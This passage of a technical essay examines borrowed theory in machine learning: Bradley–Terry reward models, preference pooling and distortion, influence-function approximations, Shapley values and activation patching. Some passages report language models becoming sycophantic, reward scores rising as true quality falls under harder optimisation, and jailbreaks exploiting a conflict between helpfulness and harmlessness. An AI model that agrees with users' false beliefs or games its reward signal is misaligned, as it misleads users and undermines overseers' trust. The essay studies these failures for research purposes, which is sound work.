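| Second group (40%) | −4 | 0.018 |
| Average of the judges' gaps | −0.4 | |
| Fit to the pooled choices | +0.14 | 0.536 |

A gets the higher fitted score, although the gap averaged over judges favours B. The formula flattens out at large gaps, so doubling a gap from 2 to 4 raises the chance that a judge picks the option they prefer only from 88% to 98%. The second group's stronger preference therefore barely shows in the data.

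Whether A is the wrong answer depends on what the developers want. Most judges prefer A, and averaging the gaps assumes that one person's 4 points are comparable with another's 2. But the fit doesn't reliably follow the majority either. If the first group favoured A by only 1 point, A would win about 45% of the comparisons and the fit would favour B. The pooled score depends on both how many people prefer each answer and how strongly they prefer it, and the shape of the curve determines how much each factor counts.

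### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A more flexible model can't recover the two groups from these data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a question on which judges split evenly in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Everyone might be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody might have a preference but everyone had to pick one. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases. Developers should respond differently to each, perhaps by averaging out the noise in the first case and personalising the answers in the second.

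Asking the same judge twice helps reveal persistent disagreement between judges. In the 60/40 example, two different judges disagree about 50% of the time, but a judge who has forgotten their first answer changes it only about 14% of the time. If all the judges had shared a score gap of 0.14, both figures would be about 50%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two rates measures persistent disagreement, and that letting judges abstain makes it possible to measure how many have no preference. So far they have tested this only on artificial data.

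Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous choices cannot determine the average of the judges' scores. They also show that developers can partly correct direct preference optimization if each comparison comes with a second one from the same person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who propose collecting richer feedback than a choice between two answers.

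Response times are another way to measure how strongly people feel. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence that accumulates until it reaches a boundary, so strong preferences produce quick choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices and response times together can recover the average preference without assuming that judges share the same values. The method does assume that every judge has the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious.

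### What the fit estimates instead

As with influence functions, researchers later worked out what the formula computes when its assumptions fail. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores rank options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, unconstrained scores, and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs. In the cycle above, every option has a Borda count of 0.5, so the scores are equal.

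This is a sensible summary of people's choices, but it depends on which alternatives the developers include. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of judge:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Score from the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the dataset and the other two are equally common, the fit ranks answer 2 above answer 1. Raising that share to 4% reverses the order, even with unlimited data. Answer 1 does better than answer 2 against answer 3, so making answer 3 more common raises answer 1's score relative to answer 2's. If all judges had the same scores, the share would not affect the order.

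Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply tests from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, to Bradley–Terry. One test, *Pareto optimality*, requires that if every judge prefers A to B, then A ranks above B. Every standard voting method passes it. Earlier work showed that Bradley–Terry also passes when each option has its own score, but Ge and colleagues prove that it can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Changing a weight to correct one pair also changes other options' scores, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong. Reward models usually learn their features, so the theorem applies directly only if developers keep the features fixed and train just the final layer. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a different way of fitting weighted sums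 that produces fewer such violations on artificial and real data.

### How much value the pooling can lose

These tests show that the fit can go wrong, but not how much users lose when it does. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by *distortion*, the best average value users could have received divided by the average value they actually receive. They assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with personal values between 0 and 1, and look for the population with the highest distortion.

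For example, suppose each user's score gap between two answers is five times the difference in value. A fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A then wins about half of its comparisons with any other answer, and the other answers tie with each other. A small adjustment to these numbers makes every pair exactly even, so no method could identify A from one comparison per user. Yet A's average value is 0.2, while every other answer's is 0.08.

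Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because at this setting the worst case for any method is a factor of at least 2.5. Nash learning achieves that limit. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model does worse, and its worst case can grow exponentially once developers penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. The fit is most accurate on the pairs that judges compare most often. If the penalty keeps the language model from giving the commonly compared answer, training selects among answers whose scores are less reliable.

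Distortion in real populations may be far below the exponential worst case for a single Bradley–Terry fit. In a small test, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, 2026) simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, a loss of about 22%. A method that adapts to each user's groups reduced the distortion to 1.08.

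### A case where the scores point the wrong way

Misspecification can even reverse which answers a reward model appears to favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies language models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. It compares answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the mistake, and averages the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer. If the judges' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, this average is positive if and only if agreeing answers have the higher average fitted score.

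Their counterexample has four answers. Answers *a* and *b* agree with the user, and *c* and *d* correct the mistake. Judges prefer *b* to *d* 98% of the time, *d* to *c* about 94% of the time and *c* to *b* about 64% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the fitted Bradley–Terry scores favour correction by 0.066. This is because *b*'s lopsided win over *d* dominates the average log-odds, while the fit gives more weight to the comparison of *b* with *c*, which occurs three times as often.

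In this example, the error happens to discourage sycophancy. If *a* and *b* were the corrections instead, the same numbers would make the reward model favour agreement even though the judges' average log-odds favoured correction.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the two signs match if the average log-odds are large enough compared with the model's prediction errors. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, average log-odds of more than 0.33 in favour of agreement guarantee that the fitted scores favour it too. A developer could estimate the average log-odds and the average error from repeated comparisons.

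A well-specified model would not remove sycophancy, because an accurate summary of biased judgements is still biased. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions that included a user's false belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the belief scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

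### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that training doesn't need accurate probabilities. Developers want to find good answers, so a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Bradley–Terry is one way to do this. Sun and colleagues propose another, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison and uses the classifier's output as the score.

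This is a good reply to the objection that the curve has the wrong shape. If judges really follow Thurstone's bell curve, the Bradley–Terry probabilities will be slightly off, but a better answer can still get a higher score. It doesn't address the other objections, because Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has one true value. If preferences form a cycle, no order is correct, and in the 60/40 example the scores put the answers in the wrong order if the goal is the average judge's preference.

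The order also isn't enough for the usual training method, which depends on the size of the scores. Suppose half of a language model's answers are plain and score 1. The other half are ambitious, and 99% of these score 0 and 1% score 2. With β = 1, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^score before rescaling, so ambitious answers make up 28% of the output. If the highest score is 10 instead of 2, the order is the same, but ambitious answers make up 99% of the output.

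Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers depends only on their order, but a reward model can order nearly all pairs correctly and still choose a bad answer. For example, if one answer in 200 contains a persuasive falsehood, and the reward model scores these answers above all the others but makes no other mistakes, it misorders only about 1% of random pairs. Developers who generate four answers and keep the highest-scoring one would get a falsehood 2% of the time, rising to more than 99% if they generate 1,000.

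Sun and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average over pairs, so it allows the reward model to put some answers in the wrong order. These errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers, which may be rare in the comparison data. Raheja and Pochhi report that as developers optimise harder, the reward model's scores usually keep rising, while the true quality of the answers rises at first and then falls. This problem would remain even if the judges agreed on everything, because a network trained on limited data can misorder answers even when the statistical model is correctly specified.

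### Why a wrong model was still productive

Bradley–Terry scores have a reasonable meaning even when the model is wrong, because they still rank answers by how often they beat the alternatives. The data is also easy to collect, since judges only have to pick one of two answers and the network can learn from answers that appear only once.

Early applications probably also avoided the worst cases, because most people prefer an answer that follows the instructions to one that ignores them. If 90% of judges favour an answer by 3 points and the rest oppose it by 1, the fitted gap and the average gap are both above 2. Pooling becomes risky when large groups want opposite things, as they might on political questions. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits how far training can exploit a mistake in the scores.

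Developers didn't have to trust the scores either, because they could ask people whether they preferred the trained model's answers to the old ones. This tests whether the whole procedure worked for those people. It doesn't show that a score measures value, and a majority could prefer the new answers even if the training made some group worse off.

Studying the false assumption also led to a useful tool. Siththaranjan and colleagues examined a dataset in which some judges had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Fitting a single reward model to this data assumes that all the judges used the same criterion. The researchers instead estimated a range of possible scores for each answer, and the range was wide where the two goals conflicted. Many *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, exploit this conflict. Lowering the scores of answers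 with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer the responses that jailbreaks produce.

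## Why the assumptions went unstated, and how to state them

The first people to apply a theory to AI were sometimes open about its assumptions. In 2017, for example, Koh and Liang devoted a subsection to non-convex losses and unfinished training. Such warnings could disappear from later work for several reasons, some of which have direct evidence while others are plausible guesses.

Assumptions also often go unstated in research that hasn't borrowed a theory. *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when interpreting linear regression assumptions* (Jones, Barnett and Vagenas, 2025) reports what statisticians found when they read 95 health papers that used linear regression, one of the most familiar methods in statistics. Only 37% of the papers reported checking any of the method's assumptions, and none reported checking all of them. Of the 28 papers that checked for a normal distribution,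 only 5 checked the model's errors, which are what the assumption applies to.

The habits of machine learning conferences can't be the whole explanation, because epidemiologists, who supplied the theory behind activation patching, often leave the assumptions unstated too. Of the 50 mediation studies covered in *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies*, five reported the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion, and 15 considered common causes of the intermediate variable and the outcome. An AI researcher who learned the method from typical applied studies would probably not have seen its assumptions stated.

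### The calculation runs either way

A formula usually returns a number whether or not its theorem holds. Occasionally the number is impossible, like the commuter's ride of minus 30 minutes or a negative learning coefficient. But an influence score or a Bradley–Terry score can be any number, so you can't tell from its value that it is wrong. Basu and colleagues had to retrain networks to discover that influence scores were often wrong for deeper ones. A false assumption can therefore go unnoticed, but this doesn't explain why someone who knows about it would leave it out.

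Software lets people run a formula without reading the theorem behind it, but packages differ in how much information they give about the theorem's conditions. torch-influence, a package for computing influence functions, comes with a warning that the curvature matrix of a neural network often fails the required condition. It can also check the matrix's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its main directions), but this option is off by default. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* introduces the method roughly as a similarity search between gradients, with damping as one of its settings.

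Developers can also adopt a theory because their software defaults to it. One version of NVIDIA's training software supports only Bradley–Terry reward models, according to *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes assumptions, which a theoretical literature accepts, from presumptions, which are common practice in a field. A developer who uses Bradley–Terry because the software offers nothing else is relying on a presumption.

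It's less certain that convenient software makes people careless. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which many data scientists trusted explanation tools too much, especially widely used ones. It warns that people tend to accept charts from SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, without questioning them. Nobody appears to have run a similar survey of alignment researchers.

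### Citing the application instead of the source

Conditions can also get lost when later papers cite the first application of a theory instead of the theory itself. The clearest example, from machine learning in general, is the term *covariate shift*. In statistics, it means that a model's inputs change while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. A 2015 paper on batch normalization, a technique for training networks, used the term for any change in the inputs. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) point out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that Google Scholar at the time listed that paper first in searches for "covariate shift", so a student who looked up the term would have found the application without the condition that the relation stays fixed.

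We don't know how often this happens. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) studies "citational amnesia", the tendency to cite too little good older work, but says this can't be measured directly because experts would have to judge which older papers should have been cited. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) suggests that citing mostly recent work is common to all fast-moving fields. Neither paper tests whether assumptions are also lost when older work goes uncited.

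Citing an application doesn't always have this effect. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) cites Koh and Liang for influence functions but still states strict convexity and a local minimum as numbered assumptions. Second-hand knowledge can also make a condition seem stricter than it is. Mlodozeniec and colleagues complain of a common belief that influence functions work only for convex losses, although a strict local minimum is enough to predict how that minimum will move.

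### What reviewers reward

Lipton and Steinhardt use *mathiness* to describe the habit of mixing formal and informal claims so that readers can't tell what the mathematics supports. An experienced postdoc told Lipton that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth. A theorem can then be included just to make a paper look technical, in which case hardly anyone cares what it assumes.

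One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples is *Adam* (2014), which introduced what became the most popular method for training neural networks. It includes a convergence theorem for convex losses, although the paper is mainly about non-convex ones, and the proof turned out to be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt also include their own papers among the examples. They suspect the causes are complacency after strong results, rapid growth, too few experienced reviewers, and incentives from the press and investors, but they label this account as speculation.

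There is better evidence that researchers fear being penalised for honesty. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) consulted 30 researchers in or near machine learning, and over half raised the worry that disclosing limitations makes rejection more likely. One listed only three or four limitations per paper, partly to avoid admitting too many to reviewers. Two junior researchers had been told by advisers that they pointed out too many limitations. Most participants had volunteered through social media, and the study did not test whether reviewers do penalise disclosure.

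Conference rules now counter this fear but don't fully cover borrowed theory. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, asks authors to discuss strong assumptions, such as a well-specified model or asymptotic approximations, as limitations, and tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about them. But it requires a full set of assumptions only for a paper's own theoretical results, so an author who uses someone else's theorem can answer "not applicable". NeurIPS's *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) require reviewers of theory papers to consider whether the assumptions are appropriate. For general papers, which NeurIPS expects to be the majority, the guidelines require reviewers to judge whether the methods are appropriate but don't mention assumptions.

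### A good score in place of an argument

A test result can make an assumption seem unnecessary. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that this is common in research on the internal workings of neural networks, and summarises the objection as "Validation is not identification." Validation measures the effect of an intervention. Identification is the argument that, under stated assumptions, only the proposed mechanism could explain that effect.

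Makelov and colleagues patched a direction in a network's internal state that appeared to represent a known feature. The model's behaviour changed as expected, but activating a different direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change. Both directions pass the test, so passing it can't show which one the model normally uses.

Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, which they chose deliberately to cover four kinds of method. One person coded them all.

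| Finding | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A section on identification assumptions | 0 |
| Partial discussion of the assumptions | 6 |
| No explicit statement of them | 4 |
| A validation score used as causal support | 5 |
| The same, but partly or with caveats | 3 |
| Validation and identification clearly separated | 2 |

The two papers in the last row, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly critiques of existing methods. The audit shows that the practice occurs in prominent work, but a small sample chosen by hand can't show how common it is. Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding standard, since a paper could state its assumptions elsewhere.

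Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither coder found a dedicated section, but abstracts don't normally show which sections a paper has, so this result adds little, although Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust. The coders agreed 57% of the time on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions. Cohen's kappa was only 0.26, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules would have the same effect. The number of papers that used a validation score as causal support was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements.

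Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics. Economists expect anyone who claims that a training course raised wages to explain why the people who took it would otherwise have earned about as much as those who didn't. Other economists may reject the explanation, but they know which assumption to dispute. Lin and Liu want to adopt this practice without the particular statistical methods.

The comparison is helpful but inexact, because economists often need assumptions to estimate an effect at all. Researchers can measure effects in a network directly, but they need assumptions to interpret them, for instance to claim that these components are the whole mechanism. The mediation studies also show that researchers can have a thorough theory of identification and still rarely state its conditions.

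### The case for going beyond the proof

A formula can be worth using even when its theorem's assumptions don't hold. Those assumptions are often sufficient but not necessary, as convexity was for influence functions, because theorists choose them to make a proof work.

Physicists and engineers have long used mathematical methods before anyone had justified them. In the late nineteenth century, Oliver Heaviside solved equations for electrical circuits by treating differentiation as if it were a number he could divide by. Mathematicians justified the method only later, but in the meantime, engineers could check its answers against real circuits.

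Adam is a more extreme case, because its original guarantee is false even for convex losses. The guarantee concerned *average regret*, which is how much worse Adam does per step than the best fixed setting. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, use one parameter between −1 and 1, and three straight-line losses that repeat forever. If the slopes are 2.1, −1 and −1, they add up to 0.1, so the best fixed setting is −1.

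Adam divides each step by the size of recent slopes. In its simplest version, which uses only the current slope, all three steps are about the same length. The slope of 2.1 moves the parameter down once and the other two slopes each move it up once, so it drifts to 1, the worst setting. Heilman and Mohanty prove that a similar example exists for every choice of Adam's two memory parameters.

A 2018 result already covered the parameter values that developers used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, but they still trained these models successfully. A variant called AMSGrad has a better guarantee, but Adam still appears to be more widely used. If engineers had waited for a valid theorem, they would have given up a very useful tool.

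Lipton and Steinhardt accept a related argument about experiments. A breakthrough 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive and the results so important that waiting for those tests may not have been worth it.

This defence holds when people can check the output with a measurement that doesn't use the formula and would come out differently if the formula misled them. People who use Adam can measure the loss on text the model wasn't trained on. Developers who use Bradley–Terry scores can ask people to judge the finished model's answers.

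The defence is weaker for a claim about a mechanism if the only support is the same kind of intervention that suggested the mechanism. It is weaker still for predictions about situations that nobody can test beforehand, such as how a model will behave with more power than its developers have ever given it. Even a successful defence of using the formula doesn't justify leaving out its conditions.

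### A procedure for stating assumptions

Finding the assumptions can be harder than writing them down. Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoAssumption* that published algorithms often mention an assumption in a single sentence or leave it in the code. They took 89 algorithms for running and compressing language models and used a language model to rewrite them as proofs, which the proof checker Lean verified. Each proof must list its assumptions and shows which conclusions depend on them.

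One of these algorithms speeds up a large language model by having a smaller one draft several words for it to check. The original version fixes the length of each draft, while a later one, SVIP, varies it. The proof shows that only the estimate of the computation required depends on a fixed length. The output is still guaranteed to have the same distribution as the large model's when the length varies. Someone borrowing a theory can make the same check by hand by asking which conclusions would no longer follow without a given assumption.

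Lin and Liu propose that authors of causal claims name their identification strategy, list its assumptions, test or stress them, and explain what happens if they fail. A borrower should also mark the conditions already known to be false. A numbered assumption of strict convexity, for example, could leave a newcomer thinking that language models satisfy it. The whole statement can fit in half a page:

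1. **The claim.** Write the conclusion in one sentence, including whether it is about a cause, a prediction or only a correlation.
2. **The conditions.** List what must be true for the formula's output to support that claim.
3. **Known failures.** Mark each condition as true, false or unknown for the system under study.
4. **Consequences.** Say what remains of the claim if each condition fails.
5. **One stress test.** Choose the unknown condition that matters most and run an experiment that could show it to be false.

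Lin and Liu acknowledge that such statements could become boilerplate. The fourth step should help, because researchers can't use generic text to explain what remains of a particular claim.

Suppose a team studies how a chatbot chooses between the polite and familiar French words for "you". The chatbot uses the polite word 10% of the time on informal prompts. This rises to 70% when the team replaces one attention head's output with that head's output from a formal prompt.

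| Step | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model relies on this head to be polite (a causal claim). |
| Conditions | (a) No other component can do the same job. (b) The patched state resembles states that real prompts produce. (c) The test prompts resemble ordinary use. |
| Known failures | (a) and (b) are unknown. (c) is false, because every prompt was a single sentence. |
| Consequences | Without (a), the head can make the model polite, but the model may not need it. Without (b), the effect may come from a pathway that ordinary prompts never use. Without (c), the claim covers only single-sentence prompts. |
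| Stress test | On formal prompts, replace the head's output with its output from an informal prompt. If the model relies on the head, the polite word should become much less common. |

The team runs the stress test, and use of the polite word falls only from 90% to 85%. Something else in the network can evidently replace most of the head's effect. The team should withdraw "relies on" and write that the head can make the model more polite on single-sentence prompts, and that (b) is still untested.

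## Make the calculation affordable

Stating a borrowed formula's assumptions doesn't help if the formula takes too much compute to use. Bradley–Terry scores never had this problem, because their loss adds almost no compute to training a network. Activation patching was practical on small models, where testing 144 attention heads takes 144 extra runs per prompt. Influence functions and Shapley values became practical for models with billions of parameters, or looked likely to, only after someone found an approximation whose compute grows roughly with the size of the model. Each approximation adds its own assumptions, which researchers should list along with the theorem's.

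### A trillion entries from two million

An influence function multiplies a gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Zhu and Cangelosi note that the number of operations needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which here means about 10¹⁸ operations.

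Koh and Liang used LiSSA, an iterative method that approaches the answer by repeatedly multiplying by the curvature matrix without storing it. Each multiplication takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of them.

*Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC), which came from research on faster training, needs only two matrices of a million entries each. It approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix. For common losses, each entry of that matrix is the average product of two weights' gradients, computed on answers drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC simplifies it in three steps:

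1. **Separate the layers.** Set the curvature between weights in different layers to zero.
2. **Split each layer in two.** A weight's gradient is its input times an error signal, the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC averages the products of inputs and the products of error signals separately, then multiplies the two averages. This is correct if inputs and error signals are independent.
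3. **Invert the two small matrices.** Combining their inverses gives the inverse for the whole layer, at a cost of about 2 billion operations.

A model with a thousand such layers has a billion parameters, and K-FAC stores 2 billion numbers for it. If the layers get wider, the computation needed for inversion grows somewhat faster than the model, because doubling a layer's width quadruples its weights but makes inversion take eight times as much computation.

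Both independence assumptions can be badly wrong. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 1% of examples and 0 otherwise, and the error signal at a neuron in the next layer is 10 on those same examples and 0 otherwise. The true curvature for the weight between them is 1% of 100, or 1. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 0.01, by the average squared error signal, 1, and gets 0.01. Without damping, dividing by this estimate makes the weight's update 100 times too large.

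Separating the layers can also hide flat directions. In the network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, raising *a* and lowering *b* to keep their product at 6 doesn't change the loss. This direction is flat only because the cross term between *a* and *b* cancels the curvature of each. K-FAC sets the cross term to zero, so the loss appears to rise in every direction.

The *eigenvalue-corrected* version, EK-FAC, fixes part of the first problem. It uses K-FAC's two matrices to choose a set of directions in the layer's parameter space, then measures the average squared gradient along each one. For the single weight above, it gets the correct value of 1. It has to store a third set of a million numbers and make another pass over the data. With many weights, the measured values are correct for the chosen directions, but those may not be the directions where the true matrix is steepest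 or flattest.

### Refining the cheap answer

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use EK-FAC as a starting point. Their method, ASTRA, multiplies the current estimate by the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, measures how far the result is from the original gradient, and uses EK-FAC to convert that difference into a correction.

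Suppose the gradient is 1 and the true curvature is 1, but EK-FAC estimates the curvature at 1.25. The first answer is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Multiplying it by the true curvature gives 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the gradient. Dividing that gap by 1.25 gives 0.16, and adding this to the first answer gives 0.96. Another round gives 0.992. ASTRA uses smaller steps because it estimates the curvature from small batches of data, but it usually converged in fewer than 200 rounds.

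Wang and colleagues tested the predictions by retraining networks on random halves of their data. The rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes was about 0.5 in many settings, and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged scores over several trained networks. The gain was greatest for a convolutional network, a type used for images, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes further simplifying assumptions for this type of network.

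Directions with low curvature mattered a great deal, and removing them made the predictions worse. Stopping LiSSA early to save time is therefore risky. Like stopping training early, it acts as extra damping, which suppresses those directions.

Even when the inverse takes little compute, searching the training data still takes a lot, because finding the most influential examples requires a gradient for every candidate. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore scored samples of 5 million sentences instead of their language models' full training sets.

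People nevertheless now use EK-FAC as a component without studying curvature themselves. For example, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to trace answers from models that read both images and text back to particular phrases and image regions in the training data.

### Shapley values and the cost of considering every group

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies four axioms:

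- **Efficiency.** The credits add up to the value of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Two contributors that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- **Null player.** A contributor that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity.** The credits for two tasks taken together are the sums of the credits for each.

Suppose a training set contains two copies of an article. Adding one copy improves the model's score by 6 points, and adding the second improves it no further. Averaged over the two orders in which the copies could be added, each contributes 3 points. A developer could use these averages to pay for the article, since they add up to the 6 points it contributed. But a developer deciding whether to remove one copy should ignore them, because removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged.

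The exact calculation needs the value of every possible group. With 30 contributors there are 2³⁰ groups, or about a billion. If evaluating each one meant training a model for a minute, the calculation would take about 2,000 years.

The usual approximation is to sample random orders, add the contributors one at a time, and average what each one adds. In the example, a copy's contribution is 6 or 0 with equal probability, so after 100 orders the estimate has a standard error of 0.3. For 30 contributors, 100 orders take about 3,000 evaluations, which is feasible for a small model but not when each evaluation means training a language model.

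Evaluations take far less compute when the contributors are a model's input features, because the model doesn't need retraining. SHAP removes a feature by replacing its value with values from other examples, called the *baseline*. One common shortcut runs the model on a sample of feature groups and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Another uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values without listing the groups. A related method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. These methods spread widely, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis.

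### Dividing credit during one training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by dividing the credit for each training step among the examples in that step's batch. Each training example's share depends on how the loss on a validation example would have changed if the step had used only some of the batch. Because Shapley values are linear, a training example's total credit is the sum of its shares over all the steps.

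A single training step changes the parameters so little that the change in loss is nearly linear in the update. The update is a sum of the examples' gradients, so each example's contribution doesn't depend on which others are present. Under this approximation, an example's Shapley value is the step size times the dot product of its gradient with the validation gradient, which can be computed without going through every group of examples.

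Computing a separate gradient for every example would still be slow. But a gradient in a simple layer is made of inputs and error signals, as in K-FAC, and here the split is exact. The dot product of two gradients therefore equals the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a sum over a million numbers with two sums over a thousand, using values that training has already computed. In a test on the smallest GPT-2, the calculation added almost no training time.

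The first-order (straight-line) approximation gives duplicates too much credit. Suppose the validation loss is half of *w*², *w* is 1, and each of two identical examples lowers *w* by 0.5. Together they bring *w* to 0 and reduce the loss by 0.5, so each should get 0.25, but the approximation gives each 0.5. A second-order version subtracts a term for the overlap between examples and gives 0.25, but it makes training about twice as slow. Real steps are much smaller, and if each example lowered *w* by only 0.05, the first-order approximation would give each 0.05, close to the correct 0.0475. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found errors generally below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one.

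They also note that the first-order score is the same as an earlier one called TracIn-Ideal, so in that case the borrowed theory justified a calculation that researchers already had. The correction for duplicates is a clearer gain from the theory.

The method measures less than retraining would. It uses the parameters from each step of the actual run, so it leaves out how an early example changed what the model learned from later ones. It also assumes plain gradient descent, which Wang and colleagues used as a stand-in for Adam, the optimizer most developers use to train language models.

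Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, find that this stand-in can be poor, although they report its correlation with the true contributions under Adam as 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another. Their corrected formula treats Adam's running averages of past gradients as fixed during each step. It reached a correlation above 0.99, and training ran at about 95% of its normal speed.

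They also estimated Shapley values by retraining with each optimizer, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimizer. This is plausible, but values estimated by retraining are noisy, so we would need to compare two sets of runs with the same optimizer to know how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

### Do the axioms survive?

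The approximations preserve different axioms:

| Axiom | Average over sampled orders | First-order credit during one run |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Holds in every order | Holds as closely as the straight-line approximation does |
| Symmetry | Holds only on average; after one order, one copy of the article has 6 and the other 0 | Copies may get different credit if training uses them at different steps |
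| Null player | Holds in every order | Holds approximately |
| Linearity | Holds if both tasks use the same orders | Holds |

These failures are mostly small or shrink with more computation. A more serious problem is that people often use even the exact values to answer a question the axioms don't address. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives an applicant an 80% chance of a loan, compared with 20% for the baseline applicant. The efficiency axiom assigns all 60 percentage points of the difference to income. It would do so whether the chance was rising or falling with income at the applicant's current salary, so the applicant can't use this number to find out whether a raise would help.

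Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that satisfy efficiency and a form of linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the model could be any function in a rich class, such as neural networks, no way of using these scores alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to a feature near a given input. This is a worst-case result, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest instead running the model repeatedly with slightly different inputs, such as a higher income for the applicant.

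The axioms therefore remain useful for dividing a fixed amount, such as a licence fee shared among publishers. They give little reason to trust that the scores predict what would happen if someone changed an input or deleted an example.

### One gradient pass instead of billions of runs

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron outputs when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words). Patching each of them for one pair of prompts would take a month at a thousand runs per second.

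*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from three passes through the model. A researcher runs the clean and corrupted prompts and records every component's output. A backward pass from the clean run's score then gives the slope of the score with respect to each output. Multiplying the change in a component's output by this slope estimates the effect of patching that component. If a neuron's output falls by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the score is estimated to drop by 0.6.

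Slopes from the clean run estimate what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect, while slopes from the corrupted run estimate the pure indirect effect. Researchers who use this method to save compute therefore still have to choose between the two effects, and backup components remain a problem.

The linear estimate fails when the slope at the starting point differs greatly from the slope over the rest of the change. An attention head gives each earlier word a weight. With two words, a word's weight depends on the gap between their scores, following the same curve as a Bradley–Terry probability. If patching lowers the gap from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the linear estimate is a drop of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found that the method missed many important components for this reason. They recompute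 the attention weights exactly and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. This fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

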